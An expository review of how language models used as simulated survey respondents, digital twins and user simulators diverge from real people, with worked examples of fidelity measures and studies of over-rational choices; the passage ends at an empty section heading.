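# How language models that play people depart from real human behaviour, and how far prompting and fine-tuning correct them

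## How language models are made to stand in for people

Since about 2022, researchers, pollsters and companies have used large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, as substitutes for people. They describe a person to the model, give it a survey question, a choice or one side of a conversation, and record the output as that person's response. A *simulated respondent* is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to answer or act as a person would. People use simulated respondents mostly to save time and money. A human survey takes days or weeks and every participant must be paid, whereas a simulated respondent can cost about a cent.

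Simulated people differ from real ones in fairly regular ways. They often choose more rationally than people do, exaggerate the differences between groups, vary too little and agree too readily. Researchers have tried to correct these differences by rewording prompts, describing the person more fully, training the model further and adjusting the results statistically, with mixed success.

### Building a simulated respondent

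Everything starts with the prompt, the text that the model receives. Venkat, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, describe a typical one. It opens with a general instruction to answer as a human being. Next comes the *persona*, the description of the person, which may run from a few demographic facts to a long personal record. The survey question follows, with its answer options, and a rule about format closes the prompt so that software can read the reply. A short invented example has all of these:

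> Answer as the person described here would. You are a 58-year-old woman in rural Ohio. You finished high school, drive a school bus, go to church most weeks and usually vote Republican. How worried are you about the cost of medical care? 1 = not at all, 2 = a little, 3 = fairly, 4 = very. Reply with the number only.

The model might return "4". The researcher then replaces the bus driver with a 24-year-old nurse in Atlanta, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged and runs it again. Doing this for a thousand personas produces a simulated sample of a thousand answers, which the researcher can tabulate like any other poll.

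A questionnaire designed for people has to be adapted before a model can answer it. Where a person would drag a slider between two labels, the model gets the labels and the permitted range as text. When later questions depend on earlier answers, ExploraTwin runs the survey in stages and adds each respondent's earlier answers to the prompt. Venkat and colleagues warn that a run can produce believable results that are unusable because the software failed to show a key image or follow a branch of the survey.

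### The model underneath

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a high probability and "bananas" a tiny one. Software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. So a model playing the same bus driver can answer 4 on one run and 3 on the next.

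A persona changes the text that precedes the answer, which changes the probability of each possible answer. If the prompt describes the bus driver as a Democrat instead of a Republican, the probability of a 4 will probably change. Nothing in this mechanism guarantees that the change matches the difference between real Democrats and real Republicans in size, or even in direction.

A *base model* is trained only to predict the next piece of text. To get an answer from it, a researcher writes a passage that the answer would naturally complete, such as a first-person life story that breaks off at "and in the last election I voted for". *Post-training* then turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, usually with examples of good replies and rewards for replies that people or automatic graders prefer. A post-trained model is more convenient because it will follow a plain instruction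 to play a bus driver. But developers have also trained it to be helpful, orderly and correct, which people filling in questionnaires often are not.

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its probabilities. *Fine-tuning on human data* uses recorded human answers or choices as the examples, with the aim of making the model better at predicting people.

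Anyone who builds a simulated sample must therefore make several decisions before collecting answers. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) highlights the choice of model, the temperature or amount of reasoning, the demographic detail in the persona and the method of sampling answers on a scale. Two careful researchers could make these decisions differently and end up with simulated samples that give different answers.

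### Samples, twins, users and agents

Researchers who use a *simulated survey sample* want the percentages, so the individual persona hardly matters. Courtney Kennedy, who heads survey methods at the polling organisation Pew Research Center, notes in its *Q&A* that some companies already ask AI what the public thinks instead of asking the public. Pew interviews only real people and runs simulations purely as experiments. After one of these experiments, Smith (2026) answered the question in the title *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* with "Not Really". *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses simulated focus groups on which political campaigns could test their messages without meeting a voter. As an example from market research, *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive, which worked with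 the consultancy PyMC Labs on simulated reactions to new personal-care products. The paper also mentions a more modest use, testing a questionnaire before real people see it.

A *digital twin* is a simulated respondent built from one real person's own answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used a public dataset in which some 2,000 Americans had each answered over 500 questions, on topics from personality to economic preferences. For each twin, they put the person's whole record, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt. Park and colleagues had earlier built twins from two-hour interviews. The great advantage of a twin is that a researcher can put a new question to both the twin and the real person and compare their answers. Peng and colleagues report that investors have put $100 million into Simile, a company that grew out of the interview work,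 and that other start-ups in the field are valued at around $1 billion.

A *user simulator* plays the human side of a conversation, usually to test or train an AI assistant. Training can take many thousands of conversations, and developers cannot hire people for all of them. The usual method, as described in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), is to tell a post-trained model to act as a user with some goal, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. The assistant isn't told the goal and has to work it out from the conversation. The alternative is to fine-tune the simulator on messages that real users wrote. Simulators are also used to test finished assistants, and a bad simulator can make an assistant look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared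 31 simulators with 451 real people on the same tasks and found that assistants succeeded more often with the simulated users, which were too cooperative.

In other simulations, which run for many steps, the model keeps a memory, makes plans and reacts to what other simulated people do. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, trace this line of work from Smallville, a virtual town of 25 simulated people, to platforms with thousands or millions of them, and to simulated cities and economies. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers built artificial social networks and changed the newsfeed algorithm to see what happens. An odd answer does more damage in these simulations than in a survey, because it becomes part of what every later step responds to.

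### Silicon samples and *Homo silicus*

The idea of simulated samples comes mainly from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a paper by political and computer scientists at Brigham Young University. They used GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020. Critics at the time complained that such models had absorbed the biases of their training text. Argyle and colleagues replied that GPT-3 contained many biases, each belonging to some group of people, and that a suitable description would bring out the matching one. They called this property *algorithmic fidelity*.

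One obstacle was that people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters. The proposed remedy, *silicon sampling*, takes the personas from a representative survey. Let *B* stand for a person's background and *V* for a vote. The share of the vote is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. Suppose there are just two kinds of voter, and that 90% of one kind and 10% of the other vote Republican. If the first kind wrote only 30% of the training text, a model with no persona might put the Republican share at 34%. With personas drawn half and half, as in the imagined electorate, the answer comes out at 50%. The survey supplies P(B), the mix of backgrounds. The model still has to get P(V | B) right, and no choice of personas can repair it if the model has learned the wrong votes for a given background.

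In the first of three studies, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short first-person life stories based on real survey participants and asked it for four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. They then hired 2,873 people to judge these lists mixed in with human ones. The judges thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, a difference well within chance. They guessed the writer's party correctly somewhat more often from a human list (60.1%) than from one of GPT-3's (52.8%).

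In the second study, GPT-3 completed life stories that ended with an unfinished sentence about how the person had voted, such as "In 2016, I voted for". The life stories came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The correlations below are of a type designed for yes-or-no outcomes, and 1 would be a perfect match.

| Election | Republican share, survey | Republican share, GPT-3 | Correlation, everyone | Correlation, pure independents |
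|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 | 0.02 |

These figures are impressive for a program that only continues text, especially since GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, before the last of these elections. But the life stories included each person's party and ideology, which are enough to guess most votes. GPT-3 agreed with the survey 97% of the time for strong partisans. For independents who leaned toward neither party, which removes the party clue, agreement in 2020 was 53%, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict.

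In the third study, GPT-3 received a person's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 survey and predicted the twelfth. The study tested whether answers that are linked in people, such as ideology and vote, are linked equally strongly in the simulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference in strength was only 0.026, although overestimates and underestimates can cancel in such an average. The study did not check whether each predicted answer matched the person's own. The researchers expected the overall pattern to match and the individual answers to vary.

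Economists developed a similar idea from *Homo economicus*, the imaginary rational person they place in a situation to work out what would happen. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) propose *Homo silicus*, a language model that a researcher can likewise give money, information and preferences. At about the same time, Aher and colleagues were rerunning classic behavioural experiments on language models.

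A survey question from 1986 described a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and about 82% of respondents thought this unfair. In one of the simulations in the 2026 revision of their paper, Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 with six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and new prices from $16 to $100. Left-wing personas condemned the increase, right-wing ones were more accepting, and steeper increases generally drew more disapproval. These patterns are believable, but the uniformity of the answers is less so. In about half of the combinations of persona and price, all 100 runs gave the same answer.

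A second simulation had 43 models play an employer choosing between two applicants for a dishwashing job, one with a year's experience and one with none. A $15 minimum wage removed much of the novice's price advantage, and the models chose the experienced worker more often, as employers had in a real field experiment.

Horton and colleagues suggest two ways a text predictor could learn to reproduce human behaviour. The training text is full of people bargaining, complaining about prices and looking for work, and it also contains much of the published social science on how people do these things. The published research also creates a risk, because a model may simply repeat the result of a famous experiment it has memorised. To test for this, they translated the shovel question into ten languages and replaced the shovels with other goods, and the pattern held. They have a financial interest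 in the company behind the simulation software, but their claims for the method are limited. They recommend it for cheap pilot studies and for finding ideas worth testing, and say that results about human behaviour still need confirmation from humans.

### Plausible answers and accurate ones

A simulation can look plausible and still fail to match what people do. The judges in Argyle's first study could assess only plausibility. They compared each list with their own idea of how a Republican or a Democrat talks, and GPT-3 had learned from text full of the same ideas. The invented bus driver who worries about medical bills is convincing for the same reason. A real bus driver with the same profile might have excellent insurance through the school district and not worry at all, which we could learn only by asking her.

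*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared the GPT-3 predictions that Argyle and colleagues had released with the answers of 4,256 participants, person by person, on four questions. The simulated answers varied about as much as the human ones, but they were less accurate for individuals than a much simpler method, which ignored the persona and predicted that each person would give the average of the other participants' answers. GPT-3's predictions accounted for only about 11% of the variation in how people departed from that average.

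The problem persists in newer models. Suchecki and Florès used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 Europeans, each based on a real participant in a large survey. The simulated answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for someone of that profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. They conclude that simulated respondents can help with early exploration, questionnaire testing and comparisons between broad groups, but advise against using them to stand in for specific individuals.

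When a language model plays the user in training, its differences from real users affect the resulting assistant. Suh and colleagues trained a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in conversations with a larger model playing the user. Its scores in those conversations rose, but when 283 real people compared it with the original, they preferred it only 51% of the time, no better than chance. A second copy, trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, was preferred to the original 58% of the time.

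## How the gap between simulated and real people is measured

How closely a simulation has to match real people depends on what it is for. A pollster who wants the average level of worry about medical bills needs only that average to be accurate. A researcher studying how divided the public is needs the full distribution of answers to be accurate, and a company selling digital twins needs each twin to match a particular person.

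Ahn and colleagues turn these needs into three levels of match. *Item-mean fidelity* requires the simulated answers to a question, or item, to have the same average as the human answers (the *item mean*). *Distributional fidelity* also requires the same spread and shape around that average. *Individual fidelity* adds the requirement that each simulated person differ from the item mean as the corresponding real person does.

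A simulation can match the average human answer without matching the distribution of answers, and it can match the distribution without matching individuals. If half the public answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5, a simulation in which everyone answers 3 has the right average but the wrong distribution. A simulation with half 1s and half 5s gets both right, but it may have given those answers to the wrong people.

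Most published studies compare only the average answers of simulated and real people. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 compared only item means, 11 compared distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions.

### Comparing answers person by person

When every simulated respondent has a human counterpart, researchers often report accuracy:

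accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute difference between human and simulated answers) / (range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7 the range is 6, so a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Peng and colleagues combine this with three other measures. For the average, they take the difference between the simulated and human means and divide it by the human standard deviation. For the spread, they use a ratio:

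ratio of standard deviations = SD(simulated) / SD(human)

A ratio below 1 means that the simulated people vary too little. The last measure is the correlation across people within one question. If *h* is a person's answer, *s* the simulated one, and *H* and *S* the averages of each, then

r = Σ(h − H)(s − S) / √[Σ(h − H)² × Σ(s − S)²].

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the simulated answers rise in a straight line with the human ones, and −1 when they fall in a straight line as the human ones rise.

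Take five people who answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, and three simulations of them:

| Simulated answers | Average (human: 3) | Ratio of SDs | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.70 | undefined |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.40 | −1 |
| 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

All three get the average right. The first misses by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, an average of 1.2, so its accuracy is 1 − 1.2/4 = 0.70. That seems fairly high for a model that gives everyone the same answer. The second matches the human spread exactly but reverses the order of the people, and its accuracy is far lower. The third predicts individuals well but has less than half the human spread.

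Accuracy is easy to misread because random guessing scores well above zero. Random answers would score 0.60 on average in this example, and they scored 0.629 across the outcomes in Peng and colleagues' mega-study. Answers near the middle of the scale score higher still, since they can never be very far off. Correlation doesn't detect a constant shift in the answers. If people answer 1, 2 and 3 and the model answers 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every answer is two points too high.

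The size of a correlation also depends on whether it is calculated across questions or across people. Nearly everyone likes public libraries more than parking fines. A model that reproduces such shared preferences, with no information about the respondent, will correlate well with almost anybody across a list of such questions, yet it can't tell one person from another on any of them. Peng and colleagues note that the much higher correlation reported for the early interview-based twins was calculated across questions. They calculate theirs across people, separately for each question.

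The simple method that beat GPT-3, predicting the other participants' average for everyone, is called the *item-mean baseline*. A simulation that scores below this baseline has added nothing at the individual level, however high its accuracy, and Ahn and colleagues found the same outcome in three other datasets. They also use the *de-meaned R²*, which gives no credit for knowing the item mean. To calculate it, they subtract the human item mean from both the human and the simulated answers, correlate the remainders across all person-question pairs, and square the correlation.

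### Comparing distributions

Often there is no human counterpart to match, only the percentages from a survey. *Total variation distance* (TVD) compares two sets of percentages:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(option) − Q(option)|

The result is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, a benchmark built from 20 datasets of human answers, turn the distance into a score by comparing the model with a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

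score = 100 × (1 − TVD(human, model) / TVD(human, uniform))

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0.

Suppose people split 60/30/10 over three options and the model predicts 90/10/0. The model ranks the options correctly, but its distance from the human answers is ½ × (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.30. The distance of a uniform guess is ½ × (0.267 + 0.033 + 0.233), or about 0.267. The model's score is 100 × (1 − 0.30/0.267) = −12.5, which is negative because the model exaggerated the majority enough to do worse than a uniform guess.

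This formula can't be computed when people's answers split evenly, because the denominator is then zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance between the uniform guess and the human answers over all questions in the dataset. If that average were 0.40, the prediction above would score 25 instead of −12.5. A published SimBench score for a single question can thus be positive even when a uniform guess would have done better on it. A positive average over a dataset, however, does mean that the model did better than uniform guessing on average. The highest overall score among the 45 models tested was 40.8, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

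The measured gap also depends on how researchers obtain the model's distribution of answers. For base models, Hu and colleagues use the probability the model assigns to each answer option. They ask post-trained models to state the percentages instead, because this matched people considerably better than the models' token probabilities did. But a model that can describe how a population splits may still give a much narrower set of answers when it plays the population's members one at a time.

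TVD also ignores the order of the options. If every human answers 1 on a five-point scale, a model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 5 both get the maximum distance of 1. *Earth mover's distance* measures how far the answers have to move to match the human ones, so the first model is one step away and the second is four. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) includes it among eight measures of how a simulated sample differs from the real one.

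### Signal, noise and the ceiling

People don't always repeat their own answers, and no simulation should be blamed for failing to predict a passing mood. To work out how much of an answer is predictable at all, Ahn and colleagues split it into four parts:

answer = item mean + general tendency + leaning on this question + noise

Suppose average support for a proposed fuel tax is 60 out of 100. One respondent tends to answer 5 points above average on every question. She also drives a lot, which lowers her support for this tax by 20 points. On the day of the survey, random noise adds 3, so her answer is 60 + 5 − 20 + 3 = 48. A month later the noise is −6, and she answers 39.

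A single answer of 48 can't reveal which part of the 12-point gap from the average will last. Repeated answers from many people can. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, whatever the two sets of departures from the item mean have in common must come from the stable parts. The correlation between the two sets then equals the stable share of the variance:

retest correlation = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance)

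Comparing each person's departures over many questions separates the stable part further, into a general tendency and the leanings on particular questions.

Ahn and colleagues separated stable differences between people from noise using 49 questions that some 2,000 Americans had answered twice, about four weeks apart. The retest correlation was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance in how far people's answers departed from each question's mean was stable and 38.8% was noise. People's general tendencies across questions accounted for only 6.4 percentage points of the stable variance. The other 54.8 came from their leanings on particular questions, which are much harder to guess from a description of the person.

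*Test-retest reliability*, meaning how closely people reproduce their own earlier answers, therefore limits how accurately a simulation can predict them. On these questions, a simulation that perfectly captured everyone's stable views would reach a de-meaned R² of 61.2%, the most possible except by luck. Using each person's earlier answer as the prediction would reach only about 37% (0.612 squared), because that answer also contains noise. So a good enough simulation could, in principle, predict people better than their own previous answers do.

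Many studies use the ceiling in a cruder way and divide the simulation's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. This can make a simulation look much better than it is. In Park and colleagues' sample of 1,052 Americans, participants gave the same answer two weeks later on 79.5% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, which is already 75% of the ceiling. Claude Opus 5.5, prompted with demographic facts alone, was right 60.4% of the time, or 76% of the ceiling. Its gain over the most common answer was only about a twentieth of the gap between that baseline and the ceiling.

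Two studies of the same digital twins reached opposite conclusions because they used different scores. Toubia and colleagues, who built the twins, found that they performed well on accuracy relative to retest accuracy. Peng and colleagues tested them on new questions, measured correlation across people, and found poor performance. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the first evaluation, the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, below the 92.6% reached by a baseline that predicts the mean answer to each item.

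### Reproducing the effect of an experiment

Researchers often want to know what a message or policy would change. In an experiment, the *treatment effect* is the average answer of people who received the message minus the average answer of people who did not. A simulation can come close on both averages and still get the difference badly wrong. For example, if a leaflet raises average support for a policy from 50 to 52 out of 100, a simulation that gives 48 without the leaflet and 56 with it is only 2 and 4 points off, but its effect is 8 points instead of 2. A simulation that gives 30 and 32 is 20 points off on both averages but gets the effect right.

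Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, also found that language models can predict people's answers almost as well as regressions do but estimate treatment effects less accurately. They used three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, to simulate each of the 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. On a 100-point scale, the simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for two ordinary regression models. The language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

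Choosing the prompt that best matched people's individual answers could make estimates of treatment effects worse. Adding answers from similar respondents to the prompt gave the lowest error on individual answers in all three models, but it increased the error on treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of environmental action, the error on the treatment effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A researcher who only had data from people who had seen no message would have picked this prompt without knowing that it made the effect estimates worse.

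Labels that are mostly accurate can still distort a comparison between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but a regression that used them was off by roughly 30%. If the errors affect one group more than another, they appear as a difference between the groups.

The strongest results for treatment effects come from Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*. They had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were too large, at around twice the real size according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. As with individual answers, the correlation can be high even when the sizes are wrong,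 because it mainly reflects whether the predictions are in the right order.

The natural baseline for a test of whether a model predicts the size of an effect is a prediction that every treatment has zero effect. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) applied this baseline to 156 comparisons from the same archive. A prediction counted as a match if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human effect lay within 0.20 standard deviations of zero. GPT-4 matched in 58 comparisons and the zero baseline matched in 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. GPT-4's other 16 matches are evidence that it had picked up something real about the treatments, because a model that ignored them and had the same noise would be expected to get fewer than two matches where the baseline failed.

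Shao and colleagues also reran two published experiments that told people how many others supported action on climate change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the human effect on three of four measures of people's intentions, but predicting no effect would have matched all four. The information had shifted real participants' beliefs about other people's views by 0.351 standard deviations, compared with 0.065 for Sonnet's simulated participants.

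### When the answers may be in the training data

All these scores could be misleading if the model is remembering published results rather than predicting behaviour. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants went along with a group's obviously wrong answer about a third of the time, a figure often repeated in textbooks and on websites. As *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) points out, a model that conforms at the same rate may be reproducing this statistic rather than responding to the group.

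*Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) explains when a model's test score overstates how well it will do on new questions. This happens if the test questions are more likely than other questions to have been in the training data and the model does better on questions it has seen. Few researchers check for this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human participants, only one of which used new scenarios.

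The cleanest check for recall is to use human results that appeared after the model's training data ended. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's correlations remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by then, which is good evidence against simple recall. The check has to be redone for every new model, because a study that was new to GPT-4 may well be in its successors' training data. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by running 19 new studies, several with newly invented materials.

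Asking the model what it remembers is less conclusive. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of Shao and colleagues' two experiments in all 20 attempts, but never reproduced the published survey figure used in the treatment. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports that three models, asked for published survey results and allowed to reply "unknown", did so in all 180 attempts. When that option was removed, two of the models gave answers that were slightly more accurate than their ordinary estimates, so they may have had some memory of the figures.

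A model can recognise a study and still not behave as people do in it. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), two models usually identified the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, but neither reproduced how people play it. GPT-OSS-120b reproduced the human pattern in a well-known study of when people call a side effect intentional, even though it couldn't identify the study.

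Hullman and colleagues describe a way to get a valid score even if the model has memorised some of the material. The researcher first lists every scenario of interest, such as all versions of a bargaining game with different stakes and numbers of players. People then play a random selection of them. The researcher uses some of these games to choose the prompt and the rest to measure its accuracy. The score applies to the whole list, including games nobody played, but not to games outside it.

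## Choices and answers that are too rational or too correct

In a 1979 study of decisions under risk, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, in imaginary money. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the gamble is worth 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200. A person who always maximises expected value would take the gamble, but 80% of respondents took the certain 3,000.

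Preferring a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 can be reasonable, because the first 3,000 may well matter more to someone than the next 1,000. But Kahneman and Tversky also offered a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and this time 65% chose the 4,000. Both probabilities are a quarter of what they were in the first choice. Let u(x) be the value a person places on an amount x, with u(0) = 0. Preferring the certain 3,000 means u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 means 0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000), and multiplying both sides by four gives u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000). No values satisfy both inequalities, so many people must have been giving extra weight to certainty itself.

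A simulated respondent is *over-rational* if it chooses the best option, or gives the factually correct answer, more often than people do. If most simulated respondents took the gamble in the first problem, their choices would mislead anyone using them to design a lottery or price an insurance policy.

### Predicting which gamble people choose

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested models for over-rationality on 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem, so the share choosing each gamble was known. The models had three tasks: predict one person's choice, predict how many people would choose each gamble, and make the choice themselves as a participant. Llama 3 in two sizes, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o did all three tasks, but Claude 3 Opus did only the first because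 of the cost. Each prompt came in two versions, one asking for the answer alone and the other for a *chain of thought*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

These are the correlations for the first task:

| | With people's choices: answer only | With people's choices: chain of thought | With expected-value choice: answer only | With expected-value choice: chain of thought |
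|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated 0.48 with the expected-value choice, while GPT-4o's predictions of those choices, made with chain of thought, correlated 0.94. The correlation was similar when the models made the choices themselves (0.93 for GPT-4o) and a little lower when they predicted how a group would split (0.85).

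Chain-of-thought reasoning made the predictions somewhat more human-like by one measure, their correlation with people's choices, which rose in every case. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.61 was also higher than the 0.48 that a simple expected-value rule would achieve. But the average squared error grew for three of the four models tested both with and without chain of thought. In a trial of 1,000 problems, models using chain of thought gave the same answer to a problem on every run, so the predicted share of people choosing a gamble was always 0% or 100%. If 60% of people choose a gamble and the model predicts 100%, the squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, even though the model has correctly identified the more popular gamble.

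Without chain of thought, the models were not especially rational. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually weighed probabilities correctly but sometimes ignored them, treating a 1% chance and a 99% chance as equal.

The prompt may have encouraged rational answers by describing the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which comes close to stating the decision rule. Varying the decision-maker's age and gender made little difference. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

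In a check on temperature settings, Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.54 between GPT-4o's choices and the expected-value choice at temperature zero, but elsewhere they report 0.94. They do not explain the difference. The higher figure is probably right, since it agrees with the results for GPT-4-Turbo and for the other two tasks.

### Reading preferences from choices

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the model a person's choice and asked it to judge how much that person liked a particular item. Alan Jern and colleagues had earlier shown people 47 such choices between bags of sweets and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person choosing liked sweet X.

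A rational observer would start from a rule for how people choose and then work backwards. A common rule makes the probability of choosing an option depend on the total value U of the items in it:

P(option j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

Suppose someone values sweets A and B at 1 each, and chooses a bag containing only sweet X over a bag containing both A and B. If they value X at 1, the probability of this choice is e¹/(e¹ + e²), or 27%. If they value X at 3, it is e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%. The choice is 2.7 times as likely from someone who values X at 3 as from someone who values it at 1, so an observer using *Bayes' rule*, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, would raise their estimate of X's value to that person. If X had been the only bag on offer, the probability would be 100% whatever X was worth, and the observer would learn nothing.

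People are very good at this, and their rankings correlated 0.98 with the rational observer's. GPT-4-Turbo couldn't rank all 47 choices at once, so each model compared them two at a time (1,081 pairs). With chain of thought, GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with the human one, against 0.65 without it. A harder version replaced the sweets with electric shocks, where choosing one shock over two reveals little about a person's tastes. GPT-4o's correlation with people was then 0.87 with chain of thought. Its correlation with the rational observer was lower, at most 0.74, so it had apparently learned some human habits of inference too.

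Liu and colleagues conclude that language models' predictions reflect an assumption people make about one another, that others will act rationally, although people often don't. If so, this helps to explain why simulated people can seem so convincing, since human judges will also expect rational behaviour. The evidence is indirect, because nobody asked people to predict others' choices in the 9,831 gambles. However, Liu and colleagues cite earlier research consistent with their conclusion, in which people underestimated how much risk would sway others.

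### Reasoning models and conversational models

All five models date from 2024. Many newer models are *reasoning models*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so they produce a chain of thought without being asked for one.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 Americans on choices between gambles. The models fell into two clear groups. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated between 0.86 and 1 with those of someone who always maximises the expected payoff. For the conversational models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was only 0.14, though the researchers had chosen gambles on which people were unlikely to maximise the expected payoff.

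The less rational models didn't necessarily imitate people well. Claude Haiku 4.5, the closest match to the human choices among the leading models, correlated with them at only 0.42. Conversational models often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the two gambles or described the same payoffs as losses instead of gains. People did so much less often in both cases, as did the reasoning models. The conversational models were therefore less rational than people in this respect, although they were more rational by another measure.

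Models and people also respond differently to how a gamble is presented. Ge and colleagues sometimes replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, from which participants could estimate the odds. The leading conversational models then moved sharply away from the choice with the highest expected payoff, while people moved closer to it. The choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed.

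The study used only variations on three basic pairs of gambles, so its exact figures may not carry over to other choices. But *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning had much the same effect in different tests. These tests measured whether models' preferences were consistent, for example whether a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Across several families of models, allowing the model to reason before answering made its preferences more consistent.

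In choices such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B switched almost completely from the safe option to the gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher. It weighted outcomes roughly by their stated probabilities and showed little *loss aversion*, the human tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

Writing emotion into the prompt, an obvious remedy, changed the model's choices more than emotion changes people's. Fear makes people more cautious, but when the prompt told Qwen3 to feel afraid, it stopped gambling almost entirely, whatever the odds. Changing the model's internal activations produced milder and more human-like shifts, but less reliably.

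### Guessing games and matching markets

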